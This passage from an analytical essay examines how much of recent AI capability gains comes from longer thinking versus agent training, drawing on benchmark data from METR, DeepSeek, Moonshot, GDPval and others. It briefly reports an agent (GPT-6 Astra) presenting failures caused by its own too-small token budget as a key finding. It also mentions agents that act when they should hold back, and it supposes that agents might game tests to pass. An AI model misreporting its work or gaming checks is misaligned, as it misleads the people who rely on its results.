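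They warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR had measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. On this view, "progress sped up" can only mean that the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human time, doubled more quickly. That is still worth knowing if one cares about human time, but it doesn't show that the models' underlying ability grew faster in any absolute sense.

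### Mathematics and software on one scale

Human time has one great advantage here, which is that it applies to mathematics problems as well as software tasks. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons in several fields from published benchmark results. The mathematics tests were MATH and Mock AIME, a set of AIME-style problems. Here is how the fields compared:

| Field | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
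|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science questions, contest programming and METR's software tasks | roughly 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | – | about 20 months |

In the first row, time horizons doubled about every three months on Mock AIME and about every four months on METR's software tasks since 2024. Mathematics was improving faster, but the gap was much smaller than the odds ratios for the first reasoning models would suggest.

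Part of the explanation may be that success falls more steeply with task length on some tests than on others. At a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of solving a task by 1.8, but at a slope of 1.2 it multiplies them by 3.3. METR found that the slope for LiveCodeBench was much higher than 0.6. If the slope for competition mathematics is also steep, odds ratios exaggerate its lead over software, but the lead remains. Even at a slope of 1.2, R1's sixfold advantage in odds over V3 on the AIME would correspond to a horizon almost three times as long, compared with 6% longer on METR's tasks.

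The mathematics horizons depend on some guesswork, because nobody timed people on the Mock AIME problems. METR started from the three hours that contestants get for 15 problems and assumed that the longest problem takes five times as long as the shortest. Spacing the times evenly on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 minutes for the first problem and 24 for the last. METR then adjusted each time for the chance that a strong contestant (one who gets about ten problems right) would solve the problem, which it put at 98% for the first and 10% for the last. If METR divided the time by the chance of success, as it did for OSWorld, the last problem counts as about four hours of work.

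Without that adjustment, no problem on the test would be longer than 24 minutes. METR made no such adjustment to its software tasks, where many people had failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model. When ErnestScribbler counted the failed attempts, the software horizons rose by 28–47%, much less than the tenfold change for the hardest AIME problem. So the horizons in the two fields are only roughly comparable, and their similarity could partly result from METR's choices. The growth rates are easier to compare, though they also depend on the spread of the assumed times.

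*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR-style horizons to mathematics problems that people usually solve by writing programs, and reached a similar view. It treats the horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, because they depend on the human times chosen, the kind of task, and the attempts available for each model.

METR's comparison also included SWE-bench Verified but had no data on o1 or o3 for that benchmark, so those results can't show how much OpenAI's first reasoning models improved software repair.

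Computer use is the clearest exception to the similar horizons. Agents operating a screen had horizons of a few minutes at most when the best models had horizons of an hour or more in programming. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which longer thinking is unlikely to fix. But the models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the page's structure as text, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole problem. METR's January 2026 note again reported a gap of 40 to 100 times and attributed it partly to poor perception.

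A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind software, which is also METR's estimate. If that lag has held, agents in early 2027 should be able to handle about an hour of work through a graphical interface, roughly what they could do at a command line in early 2025.

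## How much of the agentic gain comes from deliberation rather than from other training?

Agents improved quickly from late 2024, but thinking was only one of the things developers changed. They also gave models far more practice at coding and using tools, trained better base networks and wrote better scaffolds. Each of these changes could explain the improvement, and each would produce a different pattern of results.

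| Main source of the gain | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Longer thinking | Models that don't think are weak agents, and scores rise with the amount of thinking |
| Reinforcement learning on coding and tool use | The same base network gets much better at agent tasks with more practice, even if it thinks no longer than before |
| Better pre-training | Newer and larger base networks do better on nearly everything, including factual knowledge |
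| Better scaffolds | The same weights score higher when a new program runs the loop |

The four explanations can overlap, since one round of reinforcement learning may improve both a model's thinking and its tool use. The most useful cases are those where a developer changed only one or two of the four.

### DeepSeek retrains V4-Flash

On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, its smaller V4 model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026), the company retrained the model with a focus on agent tasks but kept the structure and size of the April preview. The next table combines DeepSeek's own scores, from FriendliAI's copy of the model card, with test results from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm. CyberGym asks agents to reproduce real security flaws, NL2Repo asks them to build a code repository from a written description,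 and CritPt consists of research-level physics problems.

| Test | April preview (%) | Retrained (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek's scores* | | | |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 15 |
| CyberGym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 2.4 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 1.8 |
| *Artificial Analysis's scores* | | | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62 | 79 | 2.3 |
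| CritPt | 8 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32 | 37 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 1.1 |

On the preview, switching thinking from off to max multiplied the odds of success by 1.37 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 1.33 on Toolathlon. Retraining raised the odds considerably more on revised versions of the same two tests. It also raised them more than a larger network did. The preview of V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash, but its odds were only 1.6 times those of the Flash preview on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.9 times on DeepSWE.

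It is not entirely clear whether the two versions ran at the same reasoning effort. The model card specifies max effort and DeepSeek's own scaffold for the retrained model's coding tests, but gives no settings for the preview. This matters most for DeepSWE, where Sun and colleagues found that raising the effort of GPT-5.6 Luna multiplied its odds of success by 83. The jump from 7.3% to 54.4% may therefore come partly from effort or the scaffold. These differences are less likely to explain the Terminal-Bench gain. The preview had scored 56.9% at max effort on version 2.0, so its 61.8% on version 2.1 doesn't look like a low-effort run, and Artificial Analysis found nearly the same starting score and most of the same gain.

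Longer thinking probably doesn't explain the gain. The retrained model generated about 206 million tokens across Artificial Analysis's set of tests, 12% fewer than the preview. That total covers questions as well as agent tasks, so the model could have generated more on the agent tasks and less elsewhere, but there is no sign of a large increase. The model's factual knowledge doesn't seem to have improved either. Its accuracy on a test of such knowledge stayed at 37%, which would be surprising if DeepSeek had pre-trained it from scratch.

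That leaves the later training, but the newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* points out that DeepSeek hasn't explained how the new round differed from the old one. More and better practice on agent tasks is the obvious candidate, especially since DeepSeek attributed nearly all of the reinforcement learning gains in V4.1-Flash, the model's successor, to data and environments. But the retrained model still thought before it acted, and its score on CritPt, a reasoning-heavy test, also rose, so it may have learned to think better without thinking longer. Testing both versions with thinking off would show how much of the gain remains.

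### Strong agents that don't think

Several models from 2025 were capable agents without extended thinking, which suggests that longer thinking is not the main source of agentic skill. One of them was Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 with thinking off. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had scored 49.2% six months earlier, although with a different scaffold.

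Moonshot trained K2 for agent work in two stages. For the first, it collected more than 3,000 real tools from public repositories and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote them tasks with explicit success criteria. Language models played the users, and a simulator executed the tool calls and tracked their effects, sometimes returning partial failures. For coding tasks, real programs ran in isolated environments instead. Another model judged each attempt, and K2 learned to imitate the attempts that met the criteria.

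The second stage was reinforcement learning. For software, Moonshot turned bug reports and proposed changes from GitHub into tasks with automated tests, and ran them on infrastructure that supported more than 10,000 environments at once. It also set a length limit for each kind of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. The company acknowledged that longer answers can help on complex problems, but thought the benefit outside reasoning tasks often didn't justify the extra computation. So K2 became good at agent work under training that discouraged long answers.

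K2 did have reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic too, and like other non-thinking models it can still reason in its ordinary messages.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, from the same month, is similar. The announcement that Willison quotes describes reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the model used tools over many turns in 20,000 parallel environments. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, Qwen3-Coder solved 67% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a scaffold called OpenHands, compared with 65.4% for Kimi K2 and about 68% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same scaffold.

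Its 2026 successor, Qwen3-Coder-Next, also has no thinking mode. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a large number of coding tasks whose results a program could check. The model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran it in the same scaffold as the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, and the smaller model did better:

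| Test | Qwen3-Coder 480B (%) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.6 | 72.4 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 38.9 | 57.8 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 1.1 |

The Terminal-Bench difference is within the margin of error. The other two differences can't come from a larger network, or from longer thinking, since neither model has a thinking mode. Better pre-training could have contributed, because the newer model has a newer base model.

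### What scaffolds can still explain

That study also lists developers' published scores next to its own, which helps show how much the choice of scaffold matters. On SWE-bench Verified, its scores for all six Qwen models were within about two points of the published ones. Good scaffolds for this test now seem to give similar results, whereas in 2024 the choice of scaffold could double GPT-4o's odds of fixing a bug.

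The results on SWE-bench Pro varied more. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 57.8% in the common scaffold, compared with its published 44.3%, an odds ratio of 1.7, while three other models scored two to four points below their published figures. A scaffold can evidently help one model more than thinking does without helping another. Some of the difference may have little to do with skill, since a scaffold could make it easier or harder to find the official fix in a project's history.

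### Adding thinking to Kimi K2

Moonshot later built a reasoning model, K2 Thinking, from the same family. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page compares it with the September 2025 version of the ordinary K2. Both have a trillion parameters and use 32 billion of them for each token.

| Test | K2, September 2025 (%) | K2 Thinking (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 51.0 | 94.5 | 17 |
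| HMMT 2025 | 38.8 | 89.4 | 13 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.1 | 83.1 | 3.8 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 33.5 | 41.9 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9 | 61.1 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.2 | 71.3 | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 44.5 | 47.1 | 1.1 |
| FinSearchComp (financial research) | 10.4 | 47.4 | 7.8 |
| BrowseComp | 7.4 | 60.2 | 19 |

K2 Thinking's gains in mathematics and software are close to those DeepSeek-V4 showed when its thinking went from off to max. This comparison is less direct because K2 Thinking also had more training, but that training should if anything have made its lead larger, and the software gains are still tiny.

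K2 Thinking gained as much over the ordinary K2 on the two search tests as on some of the mathematics tests. BrowseComp had also stood out in the tests of V4-Flash and MiniMax's M2. But Moonshot trained K2 Thinking, unlike the ordinary K2, to alternate reasoning with tool calls. Moonshot says it stays on track for 200 to 300 calls in a row, whereas earlier models got worse after 30 to 50. In the search tests it could take up to 300 steps, with 24,000 tokens of reasoning at each. Thinking, persistence and practice at searching all increased together, so the scores can't show how much each contributed.

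K2's mathematics results also show how much a tool can substitute for thinking. Access to Python raised the September K2's HMMT score from 38.8% to 70.4% without any thinking mode, closing well over half of the percentage-point gap to K2 Thinking.

Comparing the K2 models with DeepSeek-V3, whose design K2 closely follows, gives a rough idea of how much of the gains comes from deliberation and how much from other training. None of the first three models in this table generates reasoning before answering.

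| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 49.5 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 51.0 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 94.5 | 71.3 |

From the first row to the last, the odds of success rose about 20-fold on the AIME and 3.9-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Successive odds ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up, and one can ask what share of the total each step supplies. The last step, which added thinking, supplies

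$$\frac{\ln 16.5}{\ln 19.6} \approx 94\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 3.92} \approx 7\%$$

of the gain in mathematics and in software repair respectively. I wouldn't put any weight on the exact shares. Two companies built these models, K2 had different pre-training from V3, and the software scaffolds may have differed. But V3 and the first K2 were almost equally good at competition mathematics, while K2's odds of fixing a bug were three times as high. Something other than deliberation must account for most of that difference, and Moonshot's agent training is the most likely cause.

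The sequence becomes less informative after K2 Thinking because mathematics scores have almost no room to rise. Kimi K2.5, its 2026 successor, scored 96.1% on the AIME 2025 and 95.4% on HMMT in thinking mode, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5* page.

### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Reasoning training could also help agents indirectly, if learning to reason about mathematics makes a model better at other work it has never practised. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. The best predictor of whether gains carried over was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate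 worked examples.

These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, limited to those with correct answers. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Base model (%) | Imitation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
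|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning questions) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies learned mathematics about equally well, but imitation made the model worse at programming and at following instructions. Huan and colleagues suggest that this happens because imitation changes the model more. They compared the models' internal activity and word choices before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning had shifted both much less than imitation had. In mathematics, reinforcement learning mainly made logical connectives such as "but" and "so" more likely, while imitation also changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task.

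To compare how well gains carried over, they defined a transferability index, the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean of } (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{base}})/R_{\text{base}} \text{ on other tests}}{\text{mean of } (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{base}})/R_{\text{base}} \text{ on mathematics tests}}$$

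The copy trained by reinforcement learning had a transfer index of about 80 on other reasoning tests, but almost nine-tenths of the gain there came from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without thinking, did even better on ACPBench (69.3%), so the base model was probably failing at something simple, such as the format of the answers. The programming result is more informative. The odds of solving a LiveCodeBench problem rose 1.6-fold, compared with 8.4-fold on the AIME.

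So some of what a model learns from mathematics carries over, at least with reinforcement learning, but much less than the full gain. The experiment didn't test an agent in a loop with tools. The nearest evidence is R1-Zero, which was hardly better than V3 at software repair. A developer who wants a good agent apparently has to train it on agent tasks.

### Ord's case that longer outputs explain most gains

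Toby Ord reaches a different view of reasoning models in general. In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, asked how much reinforcement learning improves a model's answers at a given length, and how much it merely lets the model make use of longer ones. Call the base model's score $B$ and the reasoning model's score $R$, and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the number of tokens each normally writes. The total gain then splits into two parts:

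$$R(n_1) - B(n_0) = \underbrace{R(n_0) - B(n_0)}_{\text{better at the same length}} + \underbrace{R(n_1) - R(n_0)}_{\text{from writing more}}$$

Ord used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to separate the gains from training and from thinking. Epoch had estimated an even split, but had not adjusted for the longer answers that 3.7 Sonnet gave even with thinking off. Ord drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths and measured how far below it 3.5 Sonnet fell.

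| Test | Better at the same length | From writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This handles the difference in length better, but the split depends on which change comes first. The older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the second part needs the training as well as the extra text. Ord accepts this and describes reinforcement learning as having "unlocked" the longer reasoning.

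The data come from one pair of models, and all three tests consist of mathematics and science questions, the kind of task on which thinking helps most, so the shares can't be applied to agents. "Writing more" also means something different for an agent, because its output includes commands and code as well as thinking.

Ord's second essay that month, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the gains from more computation per answer with the gains from more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 shows AIME scores rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in computation per answer. Developers could manage such large increases at first because they had started with very little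 reinforcement learning. Ord predicted that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling", after which progress would depend mainly on longer and more expensive outputs.

Ord's essay has one piece of evidence from software, which suggests that training matters. On SWE-bench, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord attributes this to a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though OpenAI hasn't published the amount and may have changed other things too.

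Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but it calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, there are few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method more than doubled the slope.

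### Are agents buying longer tasks with more computation?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the latter matching the cost of METR's human engineers. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend, but warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an expensive model.

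Ryan Greenblatt replied in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, that an agent is no less efficient if it uses four times as many tokens on a four-hour task as on a one-hour task, because a person paid by the hour also costs four times as much. A rise in the agent's cost as a share of the human cost would be unsustainable, because it can continue only until the agent costs as much as the person. Greenblatt suspected that most progress on agents in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts used invented data to illustrate the argument. In the comments, Greenblatt added that METR's cost curves show what happens when someone stops an agent early, so an agent that knew its budget might do much better for the same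 money.

A later analysis on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, tested the argument on METR's data. For each model, it took the completed tasks near the model's 50% horizon and divided the token cost by the cost of paying a person to do them. The typical ratio for current models was about 3%, and it hadn't risen as horizons grew. Even when a task counted as done only if the agent spent no more than 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit.

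It also offers a reason for Ord's much higher figures. Successes on tasks longer than a model's 50% horizon help raise that horizon, so Ord's method needs a budget large enough for a task of about four hours but divides it by a horizon of only 1.6 hours. On tasks of one to two hours that GPT-5 completed, the median cost was $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

The new analysis also has weaknesses, since agents may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap for them. Including failures raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily even when they failed. The costs are estimates from total token counts, and METR changed scaffolds between models. The author also credits Greenblatt with the idea, so the analysis isn't an independent check. But scaffolds would have to change costs several-fold to hide a strong upward trend, and the result under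 a spending limit is hard to reconcile with the view that agents achieved longer horizons mainly by spending more.

An agent's cost relative to a person's is weak evidence of how much its gains depend on deliberation. An agent whose cost stays at 3% of a person's may still need all of its thinking, and the price per token can fall while the number of tokens rises. Experiments that switch thinking off are better evidence.

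Ord's forecasts have so far fared badly where they can be checked. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, more than a year after Ord warned that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. The price of a given level of performance has also kept falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that it fell rapidly on software engineering tests as well as in mathematics, although many record scores had depended on more expensive models. Epoch AI estimated the decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year in February 2026 and about 13-fold a year that September. The retrained V4-Flash became a much better agent while using slightly fewer tokens at the same price, but a small model that starts behind the leaders may still have cheap gains to make that the leaders have already made. Developers rarely publish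 how much reinforcement learning they do, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become more productive than Ord expected or whether developers have just done much more of it.

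## Do the gains reach paid work whose results are hard to check?

Developers train reasoning models and agents mostly on tasks that a program can score, but much paid work can't be scored this way. No program can decide whether a legal memo is persuasive or a research plan is worth the money, so someone with experience has to read it. Few researchers have varied how much a model thinks on this kind of work. Most of the evidence covers only how well strong reasoning models do it.

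### Professional tasks with more and less thinking

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is a broad early test. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took a person about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rated its work as good as the professional's or better.

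On professional tasks, GPT-4o scored 12.4%, o3 34.1% and GPT-5 38.8%, the last two at high effort. The odds ratio from GPT-4o to o3 is 3.7, compared with 5.1 on SWE-bench Verified for an early version of o3 and hundreds on the AIME. The gain on professional tasks was therefore closer to the gain in software than to the gain in mathematics, though OpenAI changed many things besides the thinking between GPT-4o and o3.

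OpenAI also ran o3 and GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort, and their scores rose with effort. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported 70.9% for the Thinking version and 74.1% for the Pro version. Pro spends more computation on each answer, and its odds were 1.2 times those of Thinking. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, both reasoning models, the odds rose 3.8-fold in four months. Neither comparison includes a model with thinking switched off, and in the DeepSeek-V4 results most of the gain came from going from no thinking to some.

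GPT-5 also did better when OpenAI instructed it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting them. This removed the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by about five percentage points. The model may well have thought more as it checked, but it had to look at the pages to see the squares.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval's fields were chosen by their share of the economy, even though many tasks in those fields can't justify the price of the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including law, finance and chip design. GDPval tasks also come with all the instructions at the start, whereas in a real job a good part of the work may be finding out what the client wants.

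A hospital study tested models on one skilled job, planning stereotactic radiosurgery, which treats a brain tumour with a single large dose of radiation. The planner has to cover the tumour while sparing nearby structures such as the brainstem and the inner ear, and protecting one structure can push more of the dose onto another. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) built an agent that adjusts the settings, has the planning software calculate the doses, and tries again up to ten times. They ran the agent on the past cases of 41 patients, using both Llama 3.1-70B, which does not reason before it answers, and QwQ-32B, which does.

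The plans hardly differed in quality. Median target coverage was 96.8% for the reasoning model's plans, 96.2% for the other model's and 96.5% for the human plans. Both agents covered at least 95% of the target for every patient. The reasoning agent's plans gave a significantly lower dose to the right inner ear than the human plans did, but did not differ significantly from them on any other measure. When a physicist asked for a tighter fit between the high-dose region and the tumour, both agents' plans improved, but only the reasoning agent's came close to the human plans.

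The agents differed more in reliability. The non-reasoning agent produced 122 outputs that the program couldn't read, a median of three per patient, compared with 25 and a median of zero for the reasoning agent. Nusrat and colleagues also searched the agents' text for signs of deliberation, and found 457 cases in which the reasoning agent checked a limit in advance and none in which the other agent did. I give that count little weight, because the search looked for phrases such as "would exceed", and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning produces few such phrases.

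The study compared two models from different companies, and developers train format-following separately. The agents also saw exact doses after every attempt, much as a programmer sees test results. The study is therefore better evidence about skilled work in general than about work that is hard to check.

Two tests described earlier come closer to measuring judgment. Higher reasoning effort did little to stop agents on CoworkerBench from acting when they should have held back, or to improve agents' choices at the decision points in *The Tasteful Agent*. Neither result suggests that more thinking improves judgment much.

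### How far strong reasoning models get on real work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six) and GPT-5 on 1.7% (four). The most common problems were poor quality (45.6%) and incomplete work (35.7%).

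GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the freelance projects, compared with 38.8% on GDPval, published a month earlier. The freelance projects are longer, and many require video, 3D models or other files that language models handle badly. The standard was also different, since an expert comparing two flawed documents may still prefer one, even if a client could reject both. Those scores are more than a year old, so they're a poor guide to current agents' abilities, but they show how much the answer depends on the choice of work and the standard used to judge it.

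Epoch AI has tested much newer models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the models by the same criteria they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that meeting 65% still means failing the task. An employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it, and the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones.

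One example shows a failure that more computation might not fix. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, and a program that checked only whether the experiment had run would have passed the work. In another task, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer made a simple one.

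In general the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. But one task has already dropped out of the test. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including two newer ones at the top of its general capabilities index. None met the standard for employees, according to Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

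Failing to reach the standard matters more when the work is hard to check. Suppose a task takes a person $H$ hours, an agent's result is acceptable with probability $p$, and checking it takes a fraction $c$ of the time the task would. If the person redoes rejected work from scratch, the time saved is

$$H - \left[cH + (1-p)H\right] = (p - c)H$$

If a test suite cuts checking time to 5% of the time needed to do the task ($c$), an agent that succeeds half the time saves 45% of the work. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, as it might for a research memo, the same agent saves nothing. Raising the success rate ($p$) from 50% to 57%, about what thinking might add on a software test, increases the saving from 45% to 52% with the test suite and from nothing to 7% for the memo. A small gain from thinking could therefore make hard-to-check work worth delegating when it otherwise wouldn't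 be.

METR has started to test judgment directly. In one task, a model designs new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers score. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments, and METR compares its performance with people's. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports the results from METR's November 2026 update. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring arguments. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Both findings about the evaluations can be true only if METR's bar is lower than the standard its staff would require to use one.

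The contrast also appears in METR's tests of single models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) called the later Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 but limited the claim to verifiable tasks.

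### Agents inside the AI companies

The companies that build the models also use them for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

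OpenAI's figures from November are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam projects an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models from their benchmark scores, and calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI observed on its own work and 177 times Google's. That puts the observed horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

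The size of this gap depends on the chosen success rate. If Udinmwen's 46% and Naam's 12 minutes describe the same agents, a logistic curve like METR's through those two points gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's 50% figure for recent models is about a working week, so the gap at that level would be closer to 20-fold. That is still large, and it is consistent with OpenAI's report that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

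The curve through the OpenAI figures is also flatter than METR's average, with a slope of about 0.4 instead of 0.6. On real work, then, task length seems to predict an agent's success less well. Other things matter more, such as vague instructions or knowledge that only the staff have. Some tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks people assign can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shrink its 80% horizon greatly and its 50% horizon much less.

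An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same job. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

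Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than most, and the experiment measures what people and models achieve together. But both models can reason, so the speed-up comes from everything Anthropic improved between them. The task is also among the easiest research tasks to check, since participants only had to time the script. The same two models might differ much less at deciding which script was worth speeding up.

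### What passing the tests leaves out

Software repair counts as a verifiable task because tests can check whether a fix works. But a project's maintainers have to keep working with the code, so they also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and avoids breaking things that the tests don't cover.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches written by AI agents. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the reviews, so some of the rejected patches might have needed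 only a small change.

This affects the measured gain from thinking as well as the scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 73.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without thinking and 80.6% with it, an odds ratio of 1.49. If maintainers rejected half of the successful patches in each group, the shares would fall to 36.8% and 40.3%, and the odds ratio to

$$\frac{40.3/59.7}{36.8/63.2} \approx 1.16$$

The assumption of equal rejection could be wrong in either direction. An agent that thinks might write cleaner code, in which case the tests miss part of the benefit, or it might use its thinking to do whatever gets the tests to pass, in which case they overstate the benefit.

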